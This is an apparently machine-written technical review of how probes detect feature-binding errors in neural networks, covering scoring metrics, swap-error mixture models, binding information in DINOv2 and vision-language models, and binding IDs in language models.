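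Shapiro and colleagues applied their method to multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. They scored it with micro-averaged F1, which pools the decisions about all labels and equals 2C / (2C + A + M), where C is the number of correctly detected labels, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. This score ignores correct "no" answers, which is sensible when most labels don't apply. If 5 of 100 labels apply to each word, a probe that always outputs "no" has a Hamming score of 95% and an F1 of zero.

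The best probes for seven languages had F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.97, but Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that these scores give little insight into which features the model represents or how the features interact. They looked at individual predictions for Hebrew, where a preposition can merge with "the" so that the article is not visible in writing. The probe's F1 for detecting the article was 0.70 when it was visible and 0.50 when it was hidden. Most of the missed articles came with other errors, such as assigning different genders to a noun and its adjective. These errors were largely absent when the probe detected the hidden article. The pooled score could not have shown that errors on different dimensions, such as definiteness and gender, clustered in the same phrases here.

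### Parse trees and dialogue records

Research on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, uses two scores that combine joint and average accuracy. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words that a parser attaches to the right word. The labelled attachment score also requires the right type of relation. In "the keys to the cabinet rattle", "keys" depends on "rattle" as its subject. If the parser attaches "keys" to "rattle" but labels it the object, the word counts towards the unlabelled score but not the labelled one.

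A word counts as correct in the labelled score only if both its attachment and its relation are right, and the score is the average over the words in the text. A parser gets no credit for recognising "keys" as a subject if it attaches the word to the wrong verb, which is reasonable because being a subject is a relation to a particular verb. Dividing the labelled score by the unlabelled score gives the accuracy of the relation among correctly attached words.

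Probing studies often use the less demanding scoring rules. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) used probes to reconstruct parse trees from the activations of 32 language models. They scored two of their three probes by the share of true links between words that appeared in the reconstructed tree. The direction of a link didn't count, so a tree with every link reversed would get full marks.

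They then tested whether models with better scores were also better at preferring grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. Over the full set of grammar tests, none of the three probes' scores was statistically significantly related to the models' performance. One possible reason is that a sentence may have a dozen links, but its grammaticality may depend on just one, such as the link between subject and verb. Agarwal and colleagues therefore scored that link on its own for some of the hardest tests. The probe found the link when the model chose the right sentence, or missed it when the model chose the wrong one, in only 40% to 60% of cases. Averaging was therefore not the only problem, because the score for the most relevant link was not a good guide to the model's behaviour either.

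In dialogue tracking, a system records what a user wants in slots for details such as price range, area and number of guests. Slot accuracy is the share of slots that are right, and joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot is right. Slot accuracy can be high for a useless system. If only 3 of 30 slots should have a value, a system that leaves everything blank scores 90% on slot accuracy but zero on joint goal accuracy.

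Joint goal accuracy can have the opposite problem and be too harsh, because a record carries over from one turn to the next. Suppose a system gets the price range wrong at the second of ten turns and never corrects it, but makes no other mistake. Its joint goal accuracy is 10%, while its slot accuracy is 97%. The same thing can happen when probes track characters' locations in a story, since one missed move makes every later state wrong. Researchers should therefore count both new errors and states that contain an error.

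### Separating imprecision, swaps and guesses

The scores so far treat each reading as either right or wrong. If a probe predicts a colour as an angle on a colour wheel, a reading can miss by 5 degrees or by 150, and a large miss can have different causes. The activation might encode the colour imprecisely or not at all, or the probe might be reading the colour of another object in the picture.

Research on human memory has a method for separating these possibilities. In a typical experiment, people look briefly at several coloured squares, see a cue for one of them, and click on a colour wheel to report its colour. Earlier work had described the answers as a mixture of imprecise memories and random guesses. Bays, Catalao and Husain (2009), in *The precision of visual working memory is set by allocation of a shared resource*, added reports of the wrong item's colour, which psychologists call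 swap errors. Grange and Moore (2022), in *mixtur*, a software package for fitting such models, write the full model as

$$p(\hat\theta) = (1 - p_n - p_u)\,\phi_\kappa(\hat\theta - \theta) \;+\; p_n \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\kappa(\hat\theta - \theta_i^{*}) \;+\; p_u \frac{1}{2\pi}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the reported colour, $\theta$ is the true colour of the target item, and $\theta_i^{*}$ are the colours of the $n$ other items. The function $\phi_\kappa$ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle. A larger $\kappa$ makes the curve narrower, which corresponds to more precise memory. The person reports another item with probability $p_n$ and guesses with probability $p_u$. A guess is equally likely to fall anywhere on the wheel, so its density is the constant $1/2\pi$.

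The model assigns a probability to each explanation of an answer rather than sorting answers into strict categories. Suppose the target is at 0 degrees, one other item is at 90, and the answer is 85. With $\kappa = 8$ (a typical error of about 20 degrees), a swap rate of 15% and a guess rate of 10%, the probability is about 91% that the answer was a swap, about 9% that it was a guess, and under 1% that it was an imprecise memory of the target.

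Bays and colleagues varied the number of items from one to six. With more items, people were less precise and made more swap errors. Precision had already fallen with two items. The average error would also have increased, but it would not have distinguished the loss of precision from the increase in swaps.

Fitting this model to a probe requires a continuous reading. For each input, the study has to record that reading and the true values for the target object and all the other objects. It also needs a way to direct the probe to one object, such as reading the activation at that object's position. The objects' colours should vary independently, because if the two objects in a picture usually have similar colours, a swap will look like a small error.

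Grange and Moore tested how well the fitting procedure recovers known values from simulated data. They recommend at least 200 trials per condition, which is rarely difficult for a probing study. The estimated swap rate was most reliable when the items were at least 15 degrees apart. The precision estimate became unstable when the guess rate was above about 50%, so the model is poorly suited to layers that contain little information about the property.

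Probes also behave differently from people when they lack information. Under the model, guesses are spread evenly around the wheel, but a probe trained to minimise squared error will tend towards the average of its training labels. If the activation contains two colours but doesn't indicate which belongs to the target, such a probe may output a colour between them, which fits none of the three categories. A probe that gives a probability for each part of the wheel avoids this problem because the researcher can see both peaks.

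The fitted swap rate measures how often answers match another item, but not why. According to *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, researchers still disagree about whether human swaps are real binding errors. Some may be informed guesses, in which a person forgets the target and reports another colour they remember. Swaps can also occur because a person remembers the colours correctly but is mistaken about which item the cue refers to.

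Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024), in *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, investigated the cause directly by recording brain activity from two monkeys. The monkeys saw one colour above another, then a cue for the upper or lower position, and reported the colour from that position by looking at it on a colour wheel. The researchers used the mixture model to estimate how likely each answer was to be a swap. They also built a linear model that predicted the brain activity for any pair of colours. When a monkey had seen green above blue, for example, they could compare the recorded activity with the model's predictions for green above blue and for blue above green.

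Before the cue, there was no strong evidence that activity on swap trials resembled the wrong arrangement, though some swaps in one monkey may have begun then. After the cue, the evidence for a wrong state was strong in both monkeys. Alleman and colleagues conclude that the monkeys generally remembered both colours correctly and then selected the wrong one. A language or vision model that reports the wrong object's colour could likewise have represented the whole scene correctly at an earlier layer. Alleman and colleagues' comparison would suit such a model well because it tests the activation against complete scenes, so separate readings don't have to be combined later.

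### How much each dimension should count

A study that reports a single score with partial credit has to decide how much each dimension counts. The simplest score is a weighted average, $\sum_k w_k a_k$, where $a_k$ is the accuracy for dimension $k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Suppose network A has an accuracy of 90% for identity and 80% for location, while network B has 80% for identity and 92% for location. With equal weights, B is better, at 86% to 85%. If identity counts twice as much as location, A is better, at about 87% to 84%. The two networks tie when identity has a weight of about 55%. Reporting this weight is more helpful than defending a particular set of weights, since readers can judge whether identity should count for more or less than that in their own application.

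An unweighted mean still involves a choice of weights. It gives every dimension the same weight, so the result depends on how the researcher divided up the content. If a study scores hue, brightness, shape and location, colour gets half of the total weight. If it instead treats colour as one dimension and splits location into horizontal and vertical position, location gets half.

Differences in chance level have a similar effect. A common correction is $(a_k - g_k)/(1 - g_k)$, where $g_k$ is the accuracy from guessing, so that guessing scores zero and perfect accuracy scores one. With ten equally common shapes and two equally common sides, the 90% for identity becomes 89%, but the 80% for location becomes 60%. The corrected figures are easier to compare, but they don't determine how much each property matters. Measuring each property in bits doesn't determine this either. Graded errors in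 position or magnitude also require a decision about how large an error has to be before it matters.

No weighted average of separate accuracies can distinguish the three arrangements of the 1,000 scenes, because $a$ and $b$ are the same in all of them. The score also needs a weight for getting the combination right. Hüllermeier and colleagues propose a family of losses that assigns importance to sets of labels, with Hamming loss and subset loss as its two extremes. For two dimensions, a score of this kind can take the form

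$$S = w_1 a + w_2 b + w_{12} J$$

where the three weights add up to 1. Setting $w_{12}$ to 0 and the other two weights to one half gives the mean, and setting $w_{12}$ to 1 gives joint accuracy. With weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, a mixed case earns a quarter of the full credit, and the three arrangements score 82.5%, 78.5% and 77.5%.

This ranking depends on the task, and for some tasks it should be reversed. A robot that has to pick up a particular object needs both the object's identity and its location, so the arrangement with 800 fully correct scenes is the best and the one with 700 is the worst. But an image search might return a picture if either the object or its location matches the request, in which case it fails only when both readings are wrong. The appropriate score is then $a + b - J$, which gives the combination a negative weight. The three arrangements score 90%, 98% and 100%,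 so the one with the most mixed cases is the best.

Researchers should therefore state their weights, and the task they come from, before comparing networks, so that nobody can choose the weights to favour one network. If they also publish the four counts, readers interested in a different task can calculate a score for it.

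## Right features on the wrong object in image models

Separate probes for colour and shape cannot detect a binding error in which two objects swap colours, because a red square with a blue circle has the same features as a blue square with a red circle. If a network represents one of these pictures as the other, even joint accuracy over the four features will be perfect, because no probe is trained to predict which colour goes with which shape.

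People make similar mistakes, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that people are prone to binding errors when they have to process a picture very quickly, because similar objects interfere with each other. People can avoid these errors by attending to the objects one at a time, which takes longer.

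To detect a binding error in a network, a researcher needs labels for whole objects, such as "red square", as well as labels for their features.

### Feature codes and object codes

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each picture with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the picture. The object code $O$ has one entry for each possible object, defined as a particular combination of features.

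| | Feature code: red, blue, square, circle | Object code: red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The object code determines the feature code, since a picture with a red square must contain something red. The feature code does not determine the object code, as the table shows. Two objects with the same colour and shape would share an entry in the object code, so Huang and colleagues let location count as a feature that separates them.

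They define the binding information in an activation $Z$ with the same measure that Harding uses, applied to the object code:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

If the two pictures in the table are equally common and there are no others, $H(O)$ is 1 bit and $H(F)$ is zero, because the feature code never changes. An activation could then carry information only about binding.

Most sets of pictures also vary in their features, which complicates the measure. If a network registers that nothing in the picture is green, this rules out green squares and green circles without any binding. Huang and colleagues therefore define a conditional form, which subtracts the information about features:

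$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

The subtraction works because $O$ determines $F$. Uncertainty about the objects is therefore the sum of the uncertainty about the features and the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. This is true both before and after looking at the activation, so the conditional form equals

$$H(O) - H(O \mid Z) - H(F) + H(F \mid Z)$$

When researchers generate the pictures themselves, they can calculate $H(O)$ and $H(F)$ exactly. They estimate the other two terms from the probes' losses. For each label, a probe's cross-entropy loss in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the correct answer, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits for 1%. The average loss for the object code can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, and it is higher if the probe predicts less well than the activation allows. Subtracting the loss from $H(O)$ therefore gives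 a cautious estimate of binding information.

A single probe for the whole object code would have to choose among an enormous number of codes. Huang and colleagues instead train one probe per object and sum the losses. Each probe receives the activation and the true labels of all earlier objects in the list, because the per-object uncertainties add up to $H(O \mid Z)$ only if each is conditioned on the earlier objects.

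### The ColorShape test

Huang and colleagues applied this method to DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes an activation, called a spatial token, for each patch. It also computes a summary token for the whole picture, and many applications use only that token.

The ColorShape test pictures use eight colours and eight shapes, giving 64 possible objects. Each picture uses six of the colours and six of the shapes. It contains 18 of the 36 objects these allow, chosen at random so that every selected colour and shape appears. There are 8,058,525,440 possible choices, so 32.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects remain once the features are known. The test set has 131 combinations of colours and shapes, none of which occur in the training set. These add 7.0 bits, so $H(O)$ is 39.9 bits.

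Always answering "present" for a feature is right 75% of the time, and always answering "absent" for an object is right 71.9% of the time. The table shows the share of these baseline errors that each kind of probe removed, then the conditional binding information as a share of the 32.9 bits possible.

| Activations and probe | Feature errors removed | Object errors removed | Conditional binding information |
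| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary token, linear probe | 70.4% | 37.4% | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic probe | 89.6% | 63.0% | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network as probe | 91.2% | 64.4% | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens, attention probe | 91.6% | 96.8% | 94.1% |

The linear probes were right about 93% of the time for features and 82% for objects, but they removed a much smaller share of the baseline errors for objects. Because the baselines are high, raw accuracy alone can make the summary token seem to encode objects nearly as well as features.

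A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, while the quadratic probe can multiply them together. Multiplication helps with conjunctions because a product can be large only when both factors are. Huang and colleagues also tested a restricted quadratic probe, which takes one weighted sum for the colour and another for the shape and multiplies the two. All red objects share the weights for "red", and all squares share the weights for "square". This probe has a sixth as many parameters, but its loss was only slightly higher, at 24.4 bits instead of 22.0. Much of the binding information in the summary token therefore seems to have this simple structure.

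The deep network did only slightly better than the quadratic probe, even though it had about 46 times as many parameters. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token probably contains less than half of the binding information. This assumes that the deep network extracted nearly all the binding information in the token. If a better probe could extract more, the true share would be higher.

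The spatial tokens contained nearly all of the information about which colour went with which shape. For each object, the attention probe gives every patch a weight, averages the patches with those weights and applies a quadratic readout to the result. When the object was in the picture, the patch with the highest weight almost always belonged to that object. The pairing is therefore easy to recover from the place where the colour and shape both occur, and much of it is lost when the network compresses the picture into one vector. But the probe learned its patch weights in training, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information in the same way.

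All the object probes also used the labels of earlier objects. Without those labels, the quadratic probe removed 50.9% of the object errors instead of 63.0%, which is a raw accuracy of about 86% instead of 90%. The accuracies in the table are therefore higher than the activations alone would give, which matters for using such probes to find binding errors in new, unlabeled pictures.

### Testing the 0.8%

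The most striking number in the table is the 0.8% for linear probes, which suggests that a weighted sum can extract almost no binding information from the summary token. But the calculation combines two different kinds of probe. The linear object probe had a loss of 34.2 bits, and Huang and colleagues paired it with the quadratic feature probe, whose loss was 1.6 bits:

$$39.9 - 34.2 - 7.0 + 1.6 = 0.3 \text{ bits}$$

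The linear feature probe had a loss of 4.4 bits. Using that figure gives

$$39.9 - 34.2 - 7.0 + 4.4 = 3.1 \text{ bits}$$

which is about 9% of 32.9 bits. The same calculation is possible for the quadratic object probe.

| | With the linear feature probe | With the quadratic feature probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear object probe | 3.1 bits (9%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Quadratic object probe | 15.3 bits (47%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |

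Huang and colleagues used the quadratic feature loss for all three probes on the summary token to compare them fairly. This is reasonable for a cautious estimate of all the binding information in the activation, since it subtracts nearly all the feature information that any of these probes found. It is less suitable for measuring what a linear readout can extract, because it subtracts feature information that only a quadratic probe could find. A weak enough object probe could even have a negative score. Pairing a strong object probe with a weak feature probe instead counts some feature information as binding.

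Using the same family for both terms avoids this mismatch but doesn't make the result exact. Each probe underestimates the information it measures, and the difference between two underestimates can be too high or too low. Studies that report conditional binding information should therefore give the loss of every probe, so readers can calculate the other combinations.

The accuracies also suggest that 0.8% understates the linear probe's performance. A probe that could identify exactly which six colours and six shapes were in the picture, but not how they were combined, could rule out 28 of the 64 objects. It would have to guess about the other 36, half of which are present, so on average it would be right about 46 of the 64, or 71.9%, which is no better than the baseline. It could use the labels of earlier objects to count how many of the 18 objects were still to come, but even perfect counting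 would raise its accuracy only to about 77%. The linear probe reached 82%, so it must have had some information about which colours went with which shapes.

The loss can hide this information because it also depends on how well the probe uses the rules of the dataset. If a set of probes ignored the activation and gave every object its average probability of 18 in 64, their total loss would be about 55 bits, or 15 bits more than $H(O)$. A linear probe can't fully represent rules such as "every chosen colour appears at least once", so part of its 34.2-bit loss may be unrelated to the activation. Researchers could measure this part by training the same probe on the earlier labels alone.

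The main comparison still holds, because the quadratic object probe recovers 12.2 bits more than the linear one with either feature probe. A weighted sum therefore cannot recover most of the binding information that these probes can recover from the summary token.

### Equal information, different errors

Binding information is an average over pictures and does not count binding errors. In the earlier example of two pictures with swapped colours, one network might always encode a pairing but get it the wrong way round in 15% of pictures, with no sign of which ones. The best possible probe would give each reading a probability of 85%, and the binding information would be 0.39 bits out of 1. Another network might encode the correct pairing in 39% of pictures and no pairing in the rest. Its binding information would also be 0.39 bits, although it never represents a wrong pairing.

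This limits what one can conclude from Huang and colleagues' other comparisons. They varied how much objects hid each other in CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple solid shapes. Conditional binding information in DINOv2-Large rose from 45.0% with the camera near the ground to 58.7% with the camera high up, where fewer objects were hidden. Hidden objects could lower the score either because the network attaches their colour to the object in front or because it does not encode them.

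DINOv2-Large and two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, had between 40% and 69% of the possible conditional binding information across four datasets, which included photographs. The version of CLIP that takes larger pictures did better on all four datasets, though by only 0.4 percentage points on CLEVR. The probes read the summary token and an average of the spatial tokens. Averaging discards much of the information about where features are, so the scores would probably be higher if the probes could read the spatial tokens separately. The figures for photographs are less certain because Huang and colleagues had to assume that objects occur in them independently.

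### How binding errors arise

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. It can make a binding error even if the patches contain the right pairings, because it still has to select the right patches when it answers. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied this selection in Qwen2-VL-7B. The model was given a grid of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one of them, and had to describe the remaining shape.

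At the last word of the caption, the model's middle layers mainly represented the position of the missing object, and later layers represented its colour and shape. Assouel and colleagues call the position signal a position ID. They propose that the model first identifies the missing object's position, then uses it to retrieve the features there.

Assouel and colleagues tested this by changing the patches' keys. Each patch has a key, a vector that later parts of the model use to decide which patches to read from. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position signals of two objects. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked for the colour of one object, the model gave the colour of the other, with success scores between 93% and 99%. The swap caused this binding error without changing the content that the model retrieves from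 each patch.

Binding errors are more common when objects share features. In a 3 by 3 grid where every object had its own colour and shape, the model's accuracy was 99%. It fell to 89% when the nine objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes. In a 4 by 4 grid, accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. The position signal was also weaker when objects shared features. Assouel and colleagues replaced the activation at layer 18 with an average from pictures that had no shared features and had the missing object at the same position. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy, raising it to 94% in the smaller grid and 70% in the larger one.

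This is good evidence that a poor position signal causes some of the errors, but the replacement activation also gave the model the missing object's position. That would have helped even if the model had instead failed to track which objects the caption had already described. In that case, the model might have selected the wrong object and described it correctly, much as the monkeys in the experiment by Alleman and colleagues generally remembered both colours and then chose the wrong one. Counting wrong answers doesn't distinguish this error from a description that combines one object's colour with another's shape. The results also come from a single model, and Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the position signal.

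Haputhanthri and colleagues offer overlapping codes as a possible explanation. They measured how the related model Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents single objects in four colours and four shapes. If the model had a separate code for each combination, its representation of a green T would be no more similar to that of a green L than to that of a red H. If it built representations from reusable parts, those of the green T and green L would be partly similar. The measured similarities fitted reusable parts better (correlation 0.93, against 0.63 for separate codes). Reusable parts help a network represent new combinations, but they make objects that share a feature easier to confuse.

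A simple calculation shows how the confusion can arise. Suppose the model is searching for a green T among 49 other objects. Each object's score is the number of features it shares with the target, and a softmax converts the scores into attention weights. If none of the other objects shares a feature with the target, the green T receives about 13% of the weight. If each of them shares one feature, it receives only about 5%. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that the model did give more attention to objects that shared a feature with the target than to objects that shared none.

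They also trained one version of the model to point to objects, giving the coordinates, colour and shape of one after another before answering, and another version to answer directly. Both were nearly perfect at finding a single target, but only the pointing version still did well with several targets. It also gave the target more attention and the other objects less. This fits the comparison with people, who avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to one object at a time. However, the pointing version had also learned from answers that named colours and shapes, so comparing the two versions does not alone isolate the effect of attending to objects separately.

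### Probes that confirm better than they reject

If a network registers which features are present but not which ones belong to the same object, a probe for "green square" should accept most pictures that contain a green square, but it should also wrongly accept pictures with a green circle and a red square.

*Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind in Qwen3-VL-4B. The pictures contained two to five coloured shapes, and the questions included whether a certain shape in a certain colour was present. Linear probes were fairly accurate when the combination was present and much less accurate when it was absent. Geetha and colleagues consider this consistent with limited binding.

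The evidence for that interpretation is weak. A probe that has no information and answers "yes" 70% of the time will be right on 70% of the pictures where the combination is present and 30% of those where it is absent. Geetha and colleagues also found the asymmetry for colour alone, which requires no binding. It would be better to divide the pictures without a green square into those that contain both green and a square and those that don't. Only a higher error rate in the first group would point to binding.

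In addition, the probes read averaged attention maps rather than the model's activations. These maps record how much weight the model gives to each position and may not contain the pairing. The model itself correctly answered 99.5% of the questions about shape and colour, so the failure to reject absent combinations seems to come from the probes, or from the maps they read, rather than from the model.

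Reading activations one object at a time has a different problem, because information about one object can spread to the patches of another. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on photographs that contained one object from each of two groups, such as animals (a cat or a dog) and furniture (a chair or a couch). They balanced the combinations so that a probe couldn't infer the animal from the furniture. The probes still identified one object from the other's patches far more often than chance.

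If a probe reads the patches of a square and outputs the colour of a nearby circle, the error could be in the probe. The patches might contain both colours and some information about which shape each belongs to, but the probe may not use it. The attention probe's success on ColorShape shows that a probe with a more flexible readout can sometimes recover the right pairing.

### Whose feature is it?

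In a binding error, the wrong feature belongs to something else in the picture, which usually isn't true of other errors. Researchers can look for binding errors by checking each wrong answer against the other objects. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with the answers of seven vision-language models in *InstaBind-Lite*. They used 524 pictures containing groups of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and recorded each object's colour and its place in the row. The 9,580 questions include "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Where is the red car?"

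Xu and colleagues count a wrong answer as misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group. If the answer is a colour that no object in the group has, they count it as a separate type of error. They also asked some of the questions again with the picture cropped closely around the object being asked about, which removes most of its neighbours. The last two columns of the table compare the full and cropped pictures on the same 4,261 questions.

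| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Misbinding, all questions | Misbinding, full picture | Misbinding, cropped picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

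The two strongest models have nearly the same accuracy but different kinds of error. About half of the wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-Plus match another object, compared with 29% for Gemini-3.5-Flash.

However, an answer can match another object by coincidence. If a model misreads a dark blue car as black and the row also contains a black car, the answer counts as misbinding. For questions about position, almost any wrong answer will match, since every position in the row belongs to some object. The cropped pictures give a rough idea of how common such coincidences are. With most of the neighbours cropped out, between 9% and 16% of the seven models' answers still matched another object in the group. This is not a clean baseline, because cropping also changes the wording of the question and may leave part of a neighbour visible. But it suggests that competition between objects explains many of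 the errors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and perhaps few of those of the strongest models.

Xu and colleagues also found that 77% to 85% of the misbinding errors matched an object directly next to the right one. They take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. In a row of $n$ objects, a randomly chosen wrong object is next to the right one with an average probability of $2/n$. Most of the groups have only three objects, and the share expected by chance across the whole benchmark is about 60%. The observed shares are clearly higher, so neighbours do seem to matter, but less than the raw figures suggest.

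Multiple-choice questions can include a baseline for binding errors. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) gives each question about colour one correct option and two wrong ones: the colour of another object in the picture and an unrelated colour. If a model's errors have nothing to do with binding, it should choose the two wrong options about equally often, unless one colour is more plausible for that object. A model might choose "brown" for a table without using the picture, so Chodavarapu also asked the questions with a plain gray image. Across three models and two wordings, accuracy on the colour questions was 18 to 39 percentage points higher with the real picture than with the gray image. On questions about parts and wholes, the real picture made almost no difference, so errors on those questions are weak evidence about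 binding in vision.

The same scoring would work for probes, although none of these studies counts binding errors in activations picture by picture. A researcher could probe for the colour at each object's location and sort the readings into the correct colour, another object's colour and a colour that isn't in the picture. With two objects of different colours and eight possible colours, a wrong reading chosen at random would match the other object's colour one time in seven. If 60 out of 100 wrong readings matched it, chance would not be a plausible explanation, but colour information spreading between patches still might be.

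Reading both objects in each picture is also important. For a red square and a blue circle, the readings might be "blue square, red circle", where the colours are swapped, or "blue square, blue circle", where blue has replaced red. Xu and colleagues ask about one object at a time, so a single wrong answer could reflect either error. Separate probes for colours and shapes could detect the replacement, because red would be missing from the feature list, but they would miss the swap because it leaves the list unchanged.

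## Right facts on the wrong entity in language models

Text can also describe several things at once, such as a row of beakers or a group of friends, and a language model has to keep track of which facts belong to which. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used linear probes to test whether models do this, and scored the same probe predictions both for each entity and for the whole situation. The models, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), are small and old, but the study is still useful because few probing studies report both scores.

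### Seven beakers

In the Alchemy task, a text describes the contents of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Li and colleagues trained each model to predict the next instruction and then froze its weights. They trained a probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described that beaker. The probe outputs one combination of amount and colour for each beaker.

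Entity exact match is the share of beakers with a correct reading. State exact match is the share of situations in which all seven readings are correct. The table also gives results for TextWorld, a text adventure game with rooms and objects.

| Source of the readings | Alchemy, beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
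| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

If errors on different beakers were independent, the probe would read all seven correctly in $0.75^7$, or about 13%, of situations for BART and 14% for T5. The figure for T5 is almost exactly that. The figure for BART is clearly lower, so its errors are spread over more situations than independence predicts. (The appendix gives an average of 2.7 wrong beakers per situation for BART, which must be a slip, since 25% of seven is 1.75.)

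This is partly because every situation contains some difficult beakers. The probe on BART misread 44.6% of the beakers that the instructions had changed, but only 13.3% of the others. By the baseline in the last row, 37.3% of beakers changed, or about 2.6 in each situation. With 2.6 difficult beakers and 4.4 easy ones, independent errors would leave about 11% of situations fully correct. That is closer to 7.6% but still too high.

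The same breakdown changes how to interpret the average of 75%. The probe on BART was right for 87% of the unchanged beakers and 55% of the changed ones. A baseline that assumes nothing changed is right for every unchanged beaker and wrong for every changed one. The probe's average is only 12 points higher than the baseline's, but nearly all the evidence that BART tracks events comes from the changed beakers.

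A wrong reading of a beaker can still be half right, with the correct colour but the wrong amount. The published scores combine the two, so they don't measure how often this happened, but the error analysis for BART gives an upper limit. In 63.2% of the wrong readings, the probe output "empty" for a beaker that contained liquid, which gets both the amount and the colour wrong. In the other 36.8%, it output the original contents, which can be half right, for example if someone drained a beaker from two units of green to one. At most 9% of all beaker readings can therefore be half right. A researcher could get the exact number by comparing the amount and the colour in each saved reading with the true ones.

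The probe probably causes many of these errors. Li and colleagues also trained a BART decoder, which is much more flexible than a linear probe, to write out the final state from the same kind of activations. It got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. A decoder can partly track the beakers itself, but this one scored 0% with a randomly initialised baseline. Li and colleagues therefore do not distinguish faults in the probe from faults in the representation in their error analysis.

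### Properties and relations

In TextWorld, the probe labels statements as true, false or unknown. Some statements describe a property of one thing, such as whether a chest is open, and others describe a relation between two things, such as whether a key is in the chest. Li and colleagues report the share of states in which the probe labeled all the properties correctly, the share in which it labeled all the relations correctly, and the share in which it did both. These three figures are enough to fill in the four-way table.

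| Readings for a whole state | BART | T5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All properties and all relations right | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| All properties right, some relation wrong | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| All relations right, some property wrong | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Some property and some relation wrong | 4.6% | 0.9% |

Nearly half of the states are mixed cases, almost all of the same kind. An entity score above 95% does not show this. Relations between rooms, such as which room is east of which, had the highest error rate for BART, at 11.8%, while the probe mislabelled whether something was open in only 0.04% of cases.

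The two tasks also differ in where the model stores the information. In Alchemy, a probe that read one beaker's contents from the description of another did barely better than always guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, reading an entity's facts from mentions of a different, randomly chosen entity lowered the entity score by only 1 to 3 points. A probe on the word "chest" can therefore read facts about a key, and its success doesn't show that the model associates those facts with the chest.

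The evidence of attachment is better for Alchemy. Li and colleagues ran the models on a text in which someone had emptied one beaker, then copied the activations for that beaker's description into a run on a text in which someone had emptied a different beaker. When T5 continued the second text, 75% of its new instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 29% to 38% without the copying. For BART, the share was 58%, compared with 16% to 20%.

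### Binding IDs

Those results do not explain how a model links a fact to one entity rather than another. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed an answer for simple texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. On their account, the model gives "Alice" and "France" a shared mark, called a binding ID, and gives "Bob" and "Thailand" a different one. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country with Bob's binding ID.

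The marks are vectors that the model adds to the content. For the $k$-th pair, the activations for the entity and its attribute are

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_E$ and $f_A$ encode which name and which country it is, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ encode only the pair. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the marks for the first and second pairs by averaging over many texts with different names and countries, so that the content cancelled out. They could then swap the marks without touching the content.

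In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on the two questions was 99% and 100% before any marks were swapped. Swapping the marks on the countries reduced it to 0% and 3%, and swapping the marks on the names instead reduced it to 0% and 1%. Swapping both made the pairs match again, and accuracy rose to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

If the marks and the content really do add in this way, a probe has to compare the marks to detect a binding error.

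### Three ways to find a partner

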